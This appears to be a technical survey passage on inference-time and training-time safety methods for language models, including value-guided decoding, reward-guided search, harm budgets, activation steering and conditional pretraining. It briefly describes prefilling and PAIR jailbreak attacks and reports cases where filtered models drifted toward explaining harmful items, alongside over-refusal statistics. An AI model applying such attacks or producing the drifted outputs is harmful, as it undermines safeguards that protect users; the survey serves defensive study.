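A harmless word can lead to a harmful answer. When Einbinder and colleagues asked Mistral 7B, a small open chat model, for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, it declined to endorse illegal activities and then wrote that it could "certainly provide some". Without their filter, the next word was "advice", and an outline of how to plan a theft followed. With the filter, the next word was "tips", and the rest of the answer was about appraising and collecting jewellery. An attribute model trained on toxic comments would have had no basis for favouring either word, because "advice" is no ruder than "tips".

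A value function measures where a word is likely to lead. It is the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the prefix:

V(prefix) = P(finished answer is safe | prefix)

The definition assumes that the base model writes the rest of the answer. The value is the same quantity as the attribute term in the Bayes rule, p(a | prefix, x), with "safe" in place of "non-toxic". A value function differs from a toxicity classifier mostly in how it is trained. The classifier learns from online comments, while the value function usually learns from the base model's own answers, which a judge labels once they are complete. The value function can therefore distinguish "stop" from "keep" in a sentence about heart tablets, if the judge recognised bad medical advice as unsafe.

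In principle, no training is necessary, because a program could have the model finish the answer a hundred times from the same prefix and count the safe results. But it would have to do this for every candidate word at every step, so researchers train a small network to predict the count instead.

In the three-word example from the Bayes rule, the chances of a non-toxic text can serve as values, which are 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.8 for C. Before the model picks a word, the value is 0.48, the average of these three weighted by the base probabilities. A true value function always equals the weighted average of its values after the next word, so its forecast rises after some words and falls after others but does not change on average.

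### Safety minus a penalty for change

Always picking the word with the highest value would be a bad idea, because the value function is only about safety. The base model's probabilities contain everything else that makes an answer good, such as grammar, relevance and factual knowledge. Most methods therefore look for a new distribution q over the next word that raises the expected value without moving far from the base distribution p. They maximise

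E_q[V] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q[V] is the average value of a word drawn from q. The KL divergence, which MaRCo used to find toxic words, is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q favours words to which the base model assigns low probability. The number λ sets the trade-off between safety and staying close to the base model, with a larger λ allowing more change.

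At the best q, moving a little probability from one word to another gains nothing. This means that V(x) − (1/λ) ln(q(x)/p(x)) must be the same for every word, and rearranging gives the solution:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(λV(x))

This table compares it with a simple filter that blocks every word with a value below 0.5:

| | Base probability | Value | Exponential weighting, λ = 2 | Filter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
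| Word A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Word B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Word C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Average value | 0.48 | | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Exponential weighting never rules a word out. Since values lie between 0 and 1, it can raise one word's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of exp(λ), or about 7.4 at λ = 2. Raising λ to 5.4 would match the filter's average value of 0.86, but A would still have a probability of nearly 0.02. The ratio of B to C would also rise, as it did with a large w in the Bayes rule, whereas the filter keeps it at the original three to two.

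### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proved that the exponential rule is the unique solution to this problem and trained a small "prefix scorer" to supply the values. They tried two kinds of training:

- The first follows FUDGE, except that each prefix gets a reward model's score for the finished answer instead of a label. Individual scores are noisy, but the scorer converges on the true value function under fairly mild conditions if the base model wrote the training answers.
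- The second uses the averaging property. The target for each prefix is the scorer's own average over the possible next words, and only complete answers get a score from the reward model. This also works with answers that the base model didn't write.

They also used the scorer in two ways. *Tokenwise* control applies the exponential formula to every token. *Blockwise* control draws K continuations of, for example, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the best score, and repeats from there.

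Tokenwise control barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, which the researchers measured together by having a larger model compare the answers with the base model's. Blockwise control improved them substantially, but neither version matched best-of-K, which generates K complete answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

A likely reason is that the scorers weren't very accurate. When Mudgal and colleagues tested them on pairs of complete answers, the scorers picked the answer people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. Best-of-K uses the reward model directly, so its scores are more accurate and based on more text. Blocks probably help because two continuations of 32 tokens differ more than two single words do, so a noisy scorer can tell them apart more easily.

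When the goal was answer length, which is easy to measure, blockwise control with 6 candidates did as well as best-of-K with 50. The scorer also worked on larger models from the same family without retraining. However, Mudgal and colleagues warn that alignment techniques improved safety inconsistently.

### Using an ordinary reward model

Reward models already exist for many purposes, so it is tempting to use one in place of a value function. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search), did this with a very simple rule. At each step, the system takes the k most probable words and gives each one the score

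base model's output for the word + w × reward of the text so far, including the word

The basic version picks the word with the highest score. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward of LLaMA 7B's answers rose by 19.56%, but the same reward model both guided the decoding and measured the improvement. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the ordinary one 64% of the time. Beyond a certain w, the answers became less coherent and even their average reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong guidance favours words that raise the reward immediately over words that lead to a good answer.

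One would expect this from a reward model applied to unfinished text. The model was trained to compare complete answers, so it may give half a sentence a low score just because it is incomplete. A value function would instead estimate how good the finished answer will be.

CARDS tries to avoid the problem by scoring the text only at natural breaks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, built it on other researchers' finding that a language model is usually confident in the middle of a phrase and uncertain at the start of a new one. CARDS uses this to divide the answer into segments:

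1. The base model writes until its uncertainty about the next word passes a threshold, or until the segment reaches a limit such as 32 tokens.
2. The reward model scores the answer so far, including the new segment.
3. If the score r is above a target τ, the system keeps the segment. If it is below, the system keeps it with probability exp((r − τ)/β) and otherwise writes another.

With β = 0.5, for example, a segment that scores one point below the target is kept about 14% of the time. The target rises as the answer gets longer, because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

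Li and colleagues found that rewards at these breaks correlated strongly with the rewards of complete answers, and concluded that an ordinary reward model can serve as a value function there. But *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that for answers longer than 128 tokens, the reward of the first third had little correlation with the final reward, even when the first third ended at a natural break. Length may explain the disagreement, since the CARDS tests didn't include such long answers. Chatbots often write answers this long, so the TreeBoN result is closer to ordinary use.

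CARDS improved safety only slightly. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 100% to 93% for LLaMA 7B and from 71% to 63% for Mistral 7B. On a second set, it fell from 96% to 91% for LLaMA and from 85% to 82% for Mistral. Mistral's average score from the guiding reward model rose from 5.05 to 12.49, but GPT-4's rating of its answers rose only from 7.05 to 7.65, so CARDS evidently raised the reward score much more than it improved the answers.

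### Filtering words by value

Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, replaces exponential weighting with a threshold c. For each new word, the system follows these steps:

1. Draw a word from the base model's distribution.
2. Estimate the value of the prefix with that word added. If it is at least c, keep the word.
3. Otherwise, draw more candidates, up to 40 in all, and keep the first that passes.
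4. If none passes, keep the candidate with the highest value.

Apart from the last step, this is the same as deleting every word below the threshold and rescaling the rest. Of all the distributions that avoid those words, the rescaled one is closest to the base model in KL divergence. Unlike the crude filter in the printer example, a value filter would block "fool" as well as "idiot".

If the predicted values are exact, the filter can't make answers less safe on average, because it removes only the least safe words. If at least one word passes at every step, every prefix it produces has at least probability c of leading to a safe answer.

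The filter is also less sensitive to small errors than exponential weighting, provided that few words have values near the threshold. In the three-word example, errors of 0.1 change nothing at a threshold of 0.5, since A stays below it and B and C stay above. Under exponential weighting, errors of the same size can shift up to 10% of the total probability at λ = 2 and up to 46% at λ = 10. If the threshold were 0.85, however, an error of 0.06 could make the filter keep C or remove B.

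### How often the filter changes a safe answer

An unnecessary intervention happens when the value dips below c on the way to an answer that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues proved that, with exact values, the share of safe answers affected is at most

c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

where p is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over safe answers. If p is 0.9 for every prompt and c is 0.3, the bound is 0.429 × 0.111, or about 4.8%.

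The proof uses the odds that the answer will turn out unsafe, (1 − V)/V. Among answers that end safely, these odds stay constant on average. In the three-word example, the odds are 0.52/0.48, or 1.083, before the model chooses a word. Of the safe answers, 10.4% go through A, 56.3% through B and 33.3% through C, after which the odds are 9, 0.111 and 0.25 respectively. The average of these odds, weighted by the shares of safe answers, is again 1.083.

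By Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games, the chance that a quantity like this ever reaches m times its starting value is at most 1/m. With p = 0.9, the odds start at 1/9. A value of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 7/3, which is 21 times the starting odds, so the chance of ever reaching 0.3 is at most 1/21, the same 4.8%.

The average in the formula equals the overall ratio of unsafe to safe answers, because a prompt with a low p produces few safe answers and so gets little weight. For a base model that is safe 84% of the time, this ratio is 0.19. Keeping the bound at 5% then requires a threshold of about 0.21, so the filter could block a word only when the answer was at least 79% likely to be unsafe. If the base model is unsafe as often as in the three-word example, the bound at c = 0.5 is 108%, which guarantees nothing.

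Real systems use learned estimates instead of exact values. An estimate can be too low or jump around for no good reason, and then the odds no longer stay constant on average and the proof fails. For instance, if the network underestimates every value by 0.2, a filter set at 0.3 blocks words with true values up to 0.5.

Einbinder and colleagues repair the guarantee by measuring the dips directly, using a technique called conformal risk control:

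1. The base model answers a set of prompts that played no part in training, and a judge picks out the safe answers.
2. For each safe answer, the program records the lowest value the network gave it at any point.
3. The program raises the threshold as far as it can while the share of safe answers with a dip below it stays within the permitted rate, less a small margin.

With 99 safe answers and a permitted rate of 5%, at most 4 may fall below the threshold. The guarantee then holds for any network, however inaccurate, but a poor network requires a lower threshold, so the filter blocks less.

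This limit still assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts and that the judge's standard for "safe" is right. It also applies only to average interference, so the filter could disturb one topic far more often than another. Most importantly, it limits only the damage to safe answers, not the number of unsafe answers that get through.

### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues used prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, the similar PKU-SafeRLHF, and HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They list Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B as base models, but don't specify which one produced the figures below. The value network had three layers and took the base model's hidden states as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 answers to each.

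The first three columns of figures give the share of harmless answers. The next gives the permitted rate of unnecessary intervention, and the last gives the share of all answers identical to the base model's.

| Dataset | Base model | Controlled Decoding | Value filter | Permitted rate | Answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 45% | 44% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.935 | 85% | 12% |
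| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.925 | 65% | 31% |

The filter made answers safer on all three datasets, but not at the low rates of interference that make the guarantee attractive. On HH-RLHF it changed 56% of answers to make about 10% more of them harmless. With a stricter limit, the benefit disappears:

| Permitted rate, HH-RLHF | Harmless | Left unchanged | Answers that used the fallback | Tokens per second |
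|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.830 | 83% | 0.5% | 69 |
| 25% | 0.895 | 64% | 1.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 0.935 | 44% | 4.5% | 62 |
| 65% | 0.960 | 31% | 9.5% | 57 |
| 85% | 0.960 | 13% | 68% | 45 |

At the 5% setting, the filter was no safer than the base model, which scored 0.84. The result on BeaverTails was similar, with 0.865 for the filter and 0.86 for the base model. An operator who wants a real gain in safety has to let the filter disturb a quarter to a half of the answers that were already fine. At 85%, most answers used the fallback, which accepts a word below the threshold, and harmlessness was no higher than at 65%.

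The comparison with Controlled Decoding isn't quite fair. Einbinder and colleagues ran it at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five settings they tried, where a word predicted to be perfectly safe gains at most 22% in probability relative to one predicted to be completely unsafe. They chose the settings so that both methods aimed at a similar minimum value, as their theory requires, but the filter was allowed to change far more. Judging by the standard errors, each figure is based on only about 200 prompts. The gap on HH-RLHF is then six answers, which could easily be chance, and only the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than the noise.

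In a better comparison, which runs every method at several strengths, the filter's answers stayed closest to the base model's at a given level of safety. The filter was about as helpful as the other methods, with no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Einbinder and colleagues also added random errors to the values, and the filter beat Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. But with the largest errors, the filter scored 0.945 on HH-RLHF, slightly better than the 0.935 it scored without added errors. Extra noise presumably doesn't improve a filter, so the higher score is more likely due to the small sample than to robustness.

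Llama 3.1 8B labelled the answers used to train the value network and also judged the results, so the filter may have learned that model's quirks along with what is unsafe. After adjusting its instructions by hand to improve agreement, the researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 answers (91%). Those instructions also do not clearly separate rude wording from harmful content. Any explicit slur makes an answer unsafe, even as an example in a warning, while dangerous medical advice is covered only by the general term "harmful".

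Given a safe and an unsafe answer, the network gave the safe one the higher value about 95% of the time. Its probabilities were less accurate, differing from the observed rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so the theoretical bound would have been unreliable without calibration.

The filter can also turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. When asked how to make a crack pipe, Mistral originally called it illegal and dangerous and discouraged drug use. After the filter rejected a word early in the first sentence, the new answer still began by condemning drugs but then offered an overview of how people make the pipe, even though the filter's permitted rate was only 5%. In another case, Mistral originally declined to explain Molotov cocktails, but the filtered answer began to describe what they contain. Exact values would prevent such damage on average, though not in every case.

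### Setting a budget for harm

The KL-penalised objective trades safety against change at a rate λ, and someone has to guess a good value for λ. It doesn't require any fixed level of safety. Two methods instead set a limit on harm and derive the penalty needed to stay within it.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. They combine the two as

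helpfulness − λ × harm

Here λ sets how heavily harm is penalized, and the program searches for the value that brings average harm down to the budget. The base model writes several answers to a small set of prompts, and the program gives each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its combined score. If the weighted average harm is over budget, the program raises λ. Average harm never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the right value.

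For example, suppose that a prompt has two equally likely answers. The first scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, and the second scores 2 and 0. With no price on harm, the first gets 73% of the weight. To bring average harm down to 0.2, its share must fall to 20%, which takes a price of about 2.4. (These numbers are invented, and the exponential weights use the scores as they stand.)

The guarantee covers the average harm over all answers, so a few very harmful answers can fit within the budget if the rest are harmless enough. It assumes that the two scores have upper and lower limits, that some way of answering stays comfortably within the budget, and that real prompts resemble the calibration prompts. It is exact only for methods that weight complete answers in this way. Best-of-N approximates this weighting and gave the best results of the decoding methods Chittepu and colleagues tested.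 When a system applies the combined score word by word, as ARGS would, they call the weight on harm a principled heuristic and don't claim that it keeps average harm within the budget.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim for a guarantee about every answer. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a budget and subtracts a cost whenever a cost model detects something unsafe in the text so far. If the budget is 1.0 and the first two sentences cost 0.3 and 0.5, only 0.2 remains, and a third sentence costing 0.4 would exceed it. The system takes the remaining budget into account when choosing its next words.

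The penalty becomes infinite once the budget runs out. A strategy with any chance of running out therefore has an infinite expected penalty, so a strategy whose expected penalty is finite must stay within budget with probability one, which is what "almost surely" means. Programs can't work with infinity, so the practical version uses a very large penalty, which the proof also covers. The system searches over several continuations. A small network estimates how each will turn out, using the base model's hidden states and the remaining budget.

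The argument requires that costs are never negative, since otherwise a polite closing sentence could offset a dangerous one. The cost model must also detect danger in an unfinished answer, and a safe continuation must exist for the system to find. In the experiments, 91.04% of answers were safe for Alpaca 7B, which has no safety training, and 100% were safe for Beaver 7B v3, which has safety training. Alpaca's failure rate of about 9% is far from the almost sure safety in the theorem, which describes a perfect solution to the budget problem. The practical search only approximates that solution.

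Other papers use terms like "hard constraints" more loosely. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) describe *ProSocialAlign* as removing harmful continuations with hard constraints, but it subtracts a "harm vector" from the model's weights, which makes harmful words less likely without making any of them impossible.

### Exact sums over a simpler model

All these methods rely on estimates because adding up every possible continuation is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token endings. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, add up every continuation, but for a much simpler model that approximates the language model.

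The simple model is a hidden Markov model. At every step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The state determines the probabilities of the next token, and then the model moves to a new state at random. What the model generates next depends on the past only through its current state, so a program needs to go through only the states, not every possible text.

The safety classifier has to be simple as well. TRACE gives each token x a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

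P(safe | text) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

The program works backwards from the end of the text. For each hidden state z, it calculates the expected product of all the weights still to come, F, from the values it has already found for the following step:

F(z, t) = Σ over next states z′ of p(z′ | z) × (average weight of a token from z′) × F(z′, t + 1)

This happens once, before decoding starts. For each candidate word, the program then only has to work out how likely each hidden state is after it, look up the stored values, and multiply the result by the base model's probability, as in Bayes' rule.

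An invented model for the printer example has one calm state and one angry state and never switches between them. The average token weight is 0.99 in the calm state and 0.90 in the angry one. With ten tokens to go, the stored values are 0.904 for the calm state and 0.349 for the angry one. If "you" makes the angry state 60% likely, its predicted safety is 0.57. If "so" makes the angry state 10% likely, its predicted safety is 0.85. TRACE would therefore favour "so" by about three to two, although neither word is offensive.

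The classifier learns its weights from texts that another system has scored, and training heavily penalizes it for missing a toxic text. The penalty is the squared difference between the logarithms of the true and predicted scores. If the classifier predicts 0.5, the penalty is 15.3 for a toxic text with a true score of 0.01, but only 0.47 for a text with a true score of 0.99. An ordinary squared error would be 0.24 in both cases.

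Weng and colleagues report that TRACE detoxified the output of GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B better than methods based on reinforcement learning, trained classifiers and sampling. Training a classifier for a new attribute takes seconds, and multiplying the predictions of two classifiers steers the model towards text with both attributes, such as text that is political and non-toxic.

The calculation is exact only for the hidden Markov model, which is much cruder than the language model it imitates, so its forecast of how a text will continue can be wrong. The classifier is a bigger limitation for harmful content. It gives each token a single weight, which amounts to a graded list of bad words, so "stop" has the same weight in "stop taking your heart tablets" as in "stop smoking". TRACE can anticipate an insult several words ahead, but its classifier can't recognise dangerous advice made up of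 ordinary words.

### The cost of looking ahead

TRACE takes about 10% longer per token than ordinary decoding, because it does most of its computation in advance. Methods that use a large reward model are far slower. Li and colleagues measured several of them on answers of up to 128 tokens. "Calls" means runs of either the language model or the reward model, and times are for 100 answers.

| Method | Calls per answer, LLaMA 7B | Minutes, LLaMA 7B | Calls per answer, Mistral 7B | Minutes, Mistral 7B |
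|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 2,580 | 235 | 2,580 | 237 |
| ARGS | 5,248 | 239 | 5,248 | 244 |
| *TreeBoN* | 902 | 96 | 625 | 63 |
| CARDS | 873 | 76 | 576 | 48 |

ARGS writes each answer once but scores 40 candidates for every token. Best-of-20 scores only complete answers but writes twenty of them. CARDS avoids both extremes and takes about 70% to 80% less time than either method. It still uses roughly five to seven times as many calls as an ordinary answer of this length, which needs 128.

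Blockwise Controlled Decoding needs about as much computation as best-of-K for the same K, but it can show the user the first block while it works on the next. Best-of-K has to finish all K answers before it can show one.

The value filter adds little computation when it rejects few words. The base model has to process a word before the filter can score it, but if the word passes, the same computation also supplies the probabilities for the next one. Only rejections create extra work, which is why speed fell from 69 tokens per second at the 5% setting to 45 at the 85% setting. The filter's network needs little computation because it uses the base model's hidden states instead of processing the text again. This also ties it to one model, so an operator who switches to another has to collect new answers, have them labelled, and train and calibrate the filter again.

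## Steering hidden activations and training on attributes

Activation steering alters the base model's hidden states, which the value filter only reads, and this changes the model's own probabilities for the next word. A developer can also intervene earlier by training the model on text chosen, labelled or rewritten for an attribute. In their simplest forms, neither method needs a second model to check the answer as it appears, so the user waits no longer than usual.

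### Adding a vector to the hidden states

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the hidden state h at one layer, with a number α that sets the strength:

h′ = h + αv

To find v, researchers usually run safe and unsafe examples through the model, average the hidden states of each group at one layer, and subtract the unsafe average from the safe one. The subtraction removes whatever the two groups share, such as ordinary grammar, but leaves accidental differences in place. If all the unsafe examples are about chemistry, v will also steer the model away from chemistry.

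Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the safe average is (2, 1) and the unsafe average is (0, 2). Then v is (2, −1). A state of (0.5, 2) is close to the unsafe average, and α = 0.5 moves it to (1.5, 1.5), much closer to the safe average. But α = 5 moves it to (10.5, −3), far from any state the later layers received in training.

The effect on word choice is easiest to see at the last layer. There, every word x has its own list of numbers, uₓ, and the model computes the word's logit by multiplying h and uₓ entry by entry and adding up the products, written h · uₓ. Ignoring a rescaling step, steering therefore raises the logit by α(v · uₓ), and the new probabilities are

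q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(α v · uₓ)

This resembles the exponential weighting in Controlled Decoding, except that v · uₓ does not depend on the prefix. A shift at an earlier layer is more flexible because later layers combine it with the context. In either case, a large enough α outweighs the prefix, and the model writes the same safe-sounding words whatever the prompt.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a model with one billion parameters. Strong steering halved the toxicity of the model's continuations of prompts about minority groups, but raised its perplexity on ordinary web text by about a third. Steering requires almost no extra computation because it adds a vector computed in advance, whereas PPLM calculated new gradients for every word.

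The vector can also point towards safe content instead of refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that does this for each category of harm. ALTSTEER's own method keeps the refusal and steers the rest of the answer towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### SafeInfer

*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) combines a shift of this kind with decoding control. The researchers derive their vector from safe examples only. They give the model about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers, followed by one more question. They average the activations of certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and sum the averages. Since they subtract nothing, the vector presumably also contains features common to any list of questions and answers. They add the vector at the ninth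 layer with a strength of 0.5.

For the decoding step, they fine-tune another model, the harmful model, on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. At each step, the system takes the larger of the steered and harmful models' probabilities for each word, rescales these values to sum to one, and subtracts 0.99 times the rescaled values from the steered model's probabilities. In an invented example, the steered model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 and "Sorry" 0.4, while the harmful model gives them 0.9 and 0.05. The larger values are 0.9 and 0.4, which become about 0.64 and 0.29 after rescaling with the remaining words. "Sure" then scores −0.14 and "Sorry" 0.12, so the answer begins with "Sorry".

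The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that Llama 2 7B Chat answered harmfully, with GPT-4 as the judge. The columns are six sets of harmful questions.

| Method | DangerousQA | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | NicheHazardQA | TechHazardQA | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12.5 | 20.0 | 49.1 | 31.6 | 43.0 | 21.6 |
| SafeDecoding | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| Vector only | 4.0 | 14.6 | 23.6 | 19.9 | 45.6 | 14.6 |
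| Decoding step only | 5.5 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| SafeInfer (both) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 1.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the decoding step. The vector alone helped on most sets, but far less, and it made the model slightly worse on TechHazardQA. On Mistral 7B, the vector alone raised the share of harmful answers on HarmEval from 35% to 46%. With the full system, Mistral still answered between 22% and 48% of harmful questions on five of the six sets with harmful content, and 29% on HarmEval.

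SafeInfer causes far fewer refusals of harmless questions than SafeDecoding. On XSTest, Llama 2's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 17.8% to 20.1% with SafeInfer and to 80.3% with SafeDecoding.

The HarmEval results are weaker evidence than the others. Banerjee and colleagues built HarmEval themselves and took both the safe demonstrations and the harmful training examples from it. They also kept only questions that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity on Perspective API. This filter removes politely worded questions about dangerous acts, which a safety system is most likely to miss.

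### A gate that decides when to intervene

Despite its name, the method in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* doesn't alter a neuron inside the language model. Its "neuron" is a small formula outside the model that decides when a safety expert should correct the next word:

1. Before answering, the base model rates the prompt from 0 to 10 for severity, actionability, evasion and targeting. A combined rating above 5 sets the strength of any correction to 0.9, and a lower one sets it to 0.1.
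2. For each new word, the program measures the disagreement between the base model and the expert, I = ½ Σ |p(x) − p′(x)|. This is 0 if their probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no likely words in common.
3. The program updates a running total, m ← (1 − 1/τ)m + I, in which older disagreements gradually fade.
4. If m reaches a threshold, the system applies SafeDecoding's correction to that word and resets m. Otherwise the base model chooses alone.

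With τ = 2 and a threshold of 1, for example, three disagreements of 0.6 in a row bring the total to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05, so the expert intervenes at the third word. If one disagreement of 0.6 is followed by two of 0.1, the total is 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.3, so the expert does not intervene.

These are the results before and after adding the method. In the prefilling attack, the attacker has already written the first ten tokens of a harmful answer. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewording the request.

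| | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling attack succeeds | 66.7% → 4.9% | 50.0% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 0.9% |
| PAIR attack succeeds | 76% → 6% | 10% → 2% | 26% → 8% |
| School maths problems solved | 21.5% → 17.8% | 81.5% → 78.8% | 93.2% → 93.3% |
| Harmless but alarming requests answered | 79.2% → 65.0% | 22.0% → 16.5% | 60.0% → 45.1% |

The gate works better than SafeDecoding against prefilling attacks because it can act anywhere in the answer. SafeDecoding controls only the first two tokens, and prefilling attacks on Vicuna still succeeded 65.8% of the time with it in place.

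The last row contradicts the paper's claim that the method reduces unsafe answers without increasing false refusals. All three models answered fewer harmless requests. Qwen3 lost a quarter of its useful answers, although it already resisted most of the attacks and had the least to gain.

### Toxic training data can make steering easier

Li and colleagues propose something that sounds perverse, which is to add toxic text to the pretraining data so that steering works better afterwards. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

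Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v has length one. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech, moving a hidden state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from informal speech. If the overlap is 0.2, the side effect is only a quarter as large. In a toy model with twelve features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

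They then trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on the same 20 billion or so tokens of filtered web text, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of each model's total. They trained a simple classifier on each attention head to tell toxic from non-toxic text, chose 30 heads that separated the two well, and steered those at three strengths. In the table, toxicity is a Perspective API score from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

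| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

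The unsteered model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the unsteered clean model. With steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model steered at the same strength. With more than 10% 4chan data, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the clean one.

The same strength setting disturbs the 4chan model more, so it's fairer to compare rows with a similar loss. With weak steering, the 4chan model still does better on both tests. At a loss of about 2.87, its advantage depends on the test. It does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but very slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

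The 4chan model was also less toxic than the clean model after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It scored 13.0 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, against 29.7 for the clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller, 25.8 against 28.0. In a jailbreak test on 200 harmful requests, strong steering reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 46% for the clean model and from 82% to 38.5% for the 4chan model. The gap between the two steered models is 15 requests, which could be chance.

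### Labelling the training text

Toxicity is hard to train out of a model. Gehman and colleagues found that further training on non-toxic text made a model less toxic when it generated text without a prompt, but toxic prompts could still lead it to produce toxic text. They wondered whether a model could ever fully unlearn the text it was first trained on.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, control the attribute from the start of pretraining. They score every sentence in the training data with a toxicity classifier, then put a "good" marker before sentences with low toxicity and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model trains on all the sentences and their markers. When someone uses the model, the system puts the "good" marker at the start, and the model continues with text like the sentences marked "good".

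This is called conditional training. It trains the model to represent p(x | prefix, good) directly, which the Bayes rule approach computes from two models during decoding. The model still learns grammar and facts from the toxic sentences, but it learns to associate their style with the other marker. CTRL labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences worked substantially better, probably because a mostly civil page can contain one toxic sentence.

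The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In 4,096 texts written without a prompt, average toxicity fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with markers. Adding the markers only in a later round of fine-tuning was much less effective. Conditional training also offered the best trade-off between toxicity and general ability among the methods tested, which included deleting the toxic documents. However, the same classifier labelled the data and scored the results, which may make the results look better than they are.

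### Training the decoding rule into the model

A developer who already has a trained model can build a similar control into its weights by fine-tuning. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, start from the value function V. For each prefix, they calculate the distribution that the Bayes rule would produce, q(x) ∝ p(x) × V(prefix, x), and train the model to minimise

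ordinary training loss + λ KL(p ‖ q)

In the three-word example, this pulls the model away from word A. The values change as the model changes, so the researchers re-estimate them over five rounds.

On ToxiGen, the share of toxic continuations from Llama 7B fell from 23.0% to 10.9%. Using a value network only during decoding brought it to 14.4%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for non-toxic text, to 12.3%. In a second test, the researchers mixed in Wikipedia text to protect the model's general knowledge. Toxicity fell to 14.2%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, dropped from 35.1 to 33.9. Reinforcement learning did slightly worse on both measures, with 15.2% toxicity and an MMLU score of 33.6. Filtering toxic examples out of the fine-tuning data hardly helped, leaving toxicity at 21.9%.

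In another experiment, Meng and colleagues trained Llama on a set of labelled toxic comments. Ordinary training made the model better at recognising toxicity but also raised the average toxicity score of its own text from 0.315 to 0.344. With the added penalty, the model recognised toxicity almost as well, and its score fell to 0.288. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a model can recognise toxicity well without producing it.

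### Rewriting the training data

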